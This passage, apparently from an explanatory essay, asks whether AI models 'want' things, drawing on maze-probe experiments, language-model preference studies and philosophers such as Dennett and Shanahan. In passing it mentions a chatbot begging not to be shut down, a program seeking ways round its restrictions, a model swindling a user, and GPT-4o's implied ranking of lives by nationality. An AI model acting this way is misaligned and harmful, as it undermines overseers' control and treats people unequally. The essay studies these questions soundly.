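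They then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who predicted its moves only from the goal in its instructions would have been right most of the time, but would not have predicted the moves towards the key.

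The researchers trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were imprecise, but even in the largest mazes they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, about 58% would have been sensible in the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, since two of the four directions are often equally good. But the result suggests that the model sometimes headed for the goal and was wrong about where it was.

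A probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The replacement affected the model's choices only when it was made in every layer at once, and only at the words for the map or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the map is close to showing it another map, so this is weak evidence about whether the model has a separate goal state. The researchers accept that they haven't shown the representations cause the behaviour. The evidence so far is that the model roughly represents where the goal is, but how that representation affects its choices is still unclear.

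Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone will find goals this way. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they take to show that networks can implement one goal in very many ways. Arghal and colleagues read a model's activity rather than its weights, so this result doesn't count directly against their probes, but it is a reason not to expect probes trained on one model to work on another.

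### What language models prefer

In the maze experiments, the researchers gave the model its goal. Others have asked whether language models also have preferences that nobody meant to give them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had them answer "A" or "B". They swapped the order of the options and repeated the questions, then fitted a score to each outcome using this formula:

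P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is the variance of that score, and Φ turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If x scores 1 higher than y on average, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The larger the model, the better a single set of scores fitted its choices. The largest models also had cyclic preferences, preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x, in less than 1% of triples, whereas tossing a coin for each choice would produce cycles in a quarter of them. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they chose their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

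Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences if asked directly.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that Mazeika's rankings persisted when the questions were translated into seven languages, rephrased, or combined with unrelated text, which suggests that the wording did not produce the rankings. In contrast, when researchers gave models questionnaires designed for people, the answers often changed with the language, the order of the questions or the format of the options.

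A more serious doubt is whether the rankings affect anything besides answers to this sort of question. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found equally coherent rankings in seven newer models, then tested whether the models would work harder for what they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people of some nationality. Three language models, which couldn't see the promised outcomes, then judged pairs of texts. With ties left out, the results were:

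| What the two prompts offered or said | How often the judges preferred the text from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A plea for excellent work, or no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, or "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

A figure of 50% means no difference. The models wrote better when told to, so they could do better than they usually did, but offering them an outcome they preferred made no reliable difference. Their work got worse when it would benefit a harmful cause (last row), so they weren't simply ignoring the consequences. They may have doubted that there was a sponsor, or the judges may have missed a small effect. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the rankings work like a person's desires.

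The rankings may influence other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers models' preferences from their choices among actions with uncertain results. These inferred preferences describe the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences do.

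A language model's preference can predict some of its behaviours and not others. If a person says she wants something, we expect her to choose it, recommend it and make an effort to get it. Finding one of these behaviours in a model isn't yet a reason to expect the others.

### What "really" could mean

Daniel Dennett thought that wanting was mostly a matter of prediction. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described a strategy of treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behavior. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is wouldn't help anyone predict anything they didn't already know.

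In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that wants are more than an observer's interpretation. He used the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid turn on and off according to a simple rule. Someone who calculates every cell will get every prediction right, but someone who notices that a small group of cells, called a glider, moves diagonally across the grid can predict nearly as much with very little effort. The glider is a real pattern because it allows a shorter description than a list of every cell. On this view, Owen could calculate every step of the program and still miss a real pattern that Nadia has noticed. Asking whether the program "really" wants something would only be asking whether there is such a pattern. Dennett also accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour and predict it equally well, with no deeper fact about which pattern is right.

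List sets a somewhat higher standard. He thinks a system is an agent if we can't understand and predict its behaviour without viewing it as one, just as software engineers have to describe a computer in terms of its software. But it's unclear who "we" are, because an engineer with enough computing power might not have to.

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism, a view related to Dennett's, which holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of what it does. On this view, to ask whether a system really wants something is to ask whether that desire belongs to the best interpretation. An interpreter might compare the hypothesis that a chatbot wants to help its users with the hypothesis that it wants to continue a text in a likely way. If she says that a model wants the outcomes it ranks highly,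 she has to explain results like those in the table, where it doesn't work harder for them.

*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. If it begs a user not to shut it down, the character wants to survive, but it doesn't follow that the system does. When someone asks whether the chatbot really wants to survive, "really" marks the difference between the two. The paper illustrates this difference with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a language model need not have settled on one. If you return to the same point in the game and ask it again to reveal the object, it may name a different one that also fits all its earlier answers.

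The stable rankings are some evidence against this view, since they suggest that something stays the same across conversations. But rewording a question doesn't change the character the model plays. A better test would change the character and see whether the ranking changed too.

Other philosophers think that wanting requires feeling. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who can't act and have no disposition to. They care a great deal about the weather, hope for sun and are pleased when it comes. If they want the sun to shine, then wanting has more to do with being pleased than with steering towards a result. On this view, no score for goal-directedness could show that the program wants the file. Whether it "really" wants the file is a question about feeling, so Owen is right to keep wondering after everyone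 has agreed about the program's behaviour.

These philosophers could all agree about what the program will do next. They disagree about which question the word "really" raises, and much of that disagreement would disappear if people said which one they meant. We may even be able to decide arbitrarily whether to use the word "want" for a system that steers without feeling, but we can't decide that way whether it would be wrong to thwart the system. Neither Byrnes's account nor the category network answers that moral question.

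### Explanation as an excuse

Someone might object that this kind of explanation is dangerous because it can be used to dismiss warnings about what a program will do. Suppose an engineer warns that a program keeps looking for ways round its restrictions, and her manager replies that people see wants in mice and cartoons too. He is using an argument against an inner source of action to dismiss a prediction. Shanahan and his colleagues explicitly warn against this, writing that a chatbot playing a character determined to survive could do at least as much harm as a real person under threat. Similarly, a user swindled by a language model playing a part still loses the money.

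This is a good objection to the manager, but the explanation doesn't support him. Suppose a charity uses a language model both to recommend which clinics to fund and to write the appeals for them. Its director reads that such models rank people's lives by nationality. She could decide that the researchers are projecting human prejudices onto a machine and do nothing, or she could worry that the model will write weak appeals for the countries it ranks low.

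The evidence suggests that she should worry about biased recommendations instead. Zhou and Ackerman included nationalities among their outcomes and found no sign that models wrote worse for the ones they ranked low. But Slama and colleagues found that advice about donations did follow models' preferences, so the recommendations may be biased even if the appeals aren't. She can check by giving the model pairs of applications that differ only in country and counting how often it recommends each one. If it consistently favours one country, patients elsewhere will lose money whether or not the model feels anything about them.

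She might then tell the model to ignore nationality and find that the bias disappears from her test pairs. She would also have to test applications that mention only a city or a surname to know whether the bias is absent there. If researchers could identify the internal state that produces the bias and show that changing it changes the recommendations, she would have a better reason to trust the model with applications she hasn't thought to test.
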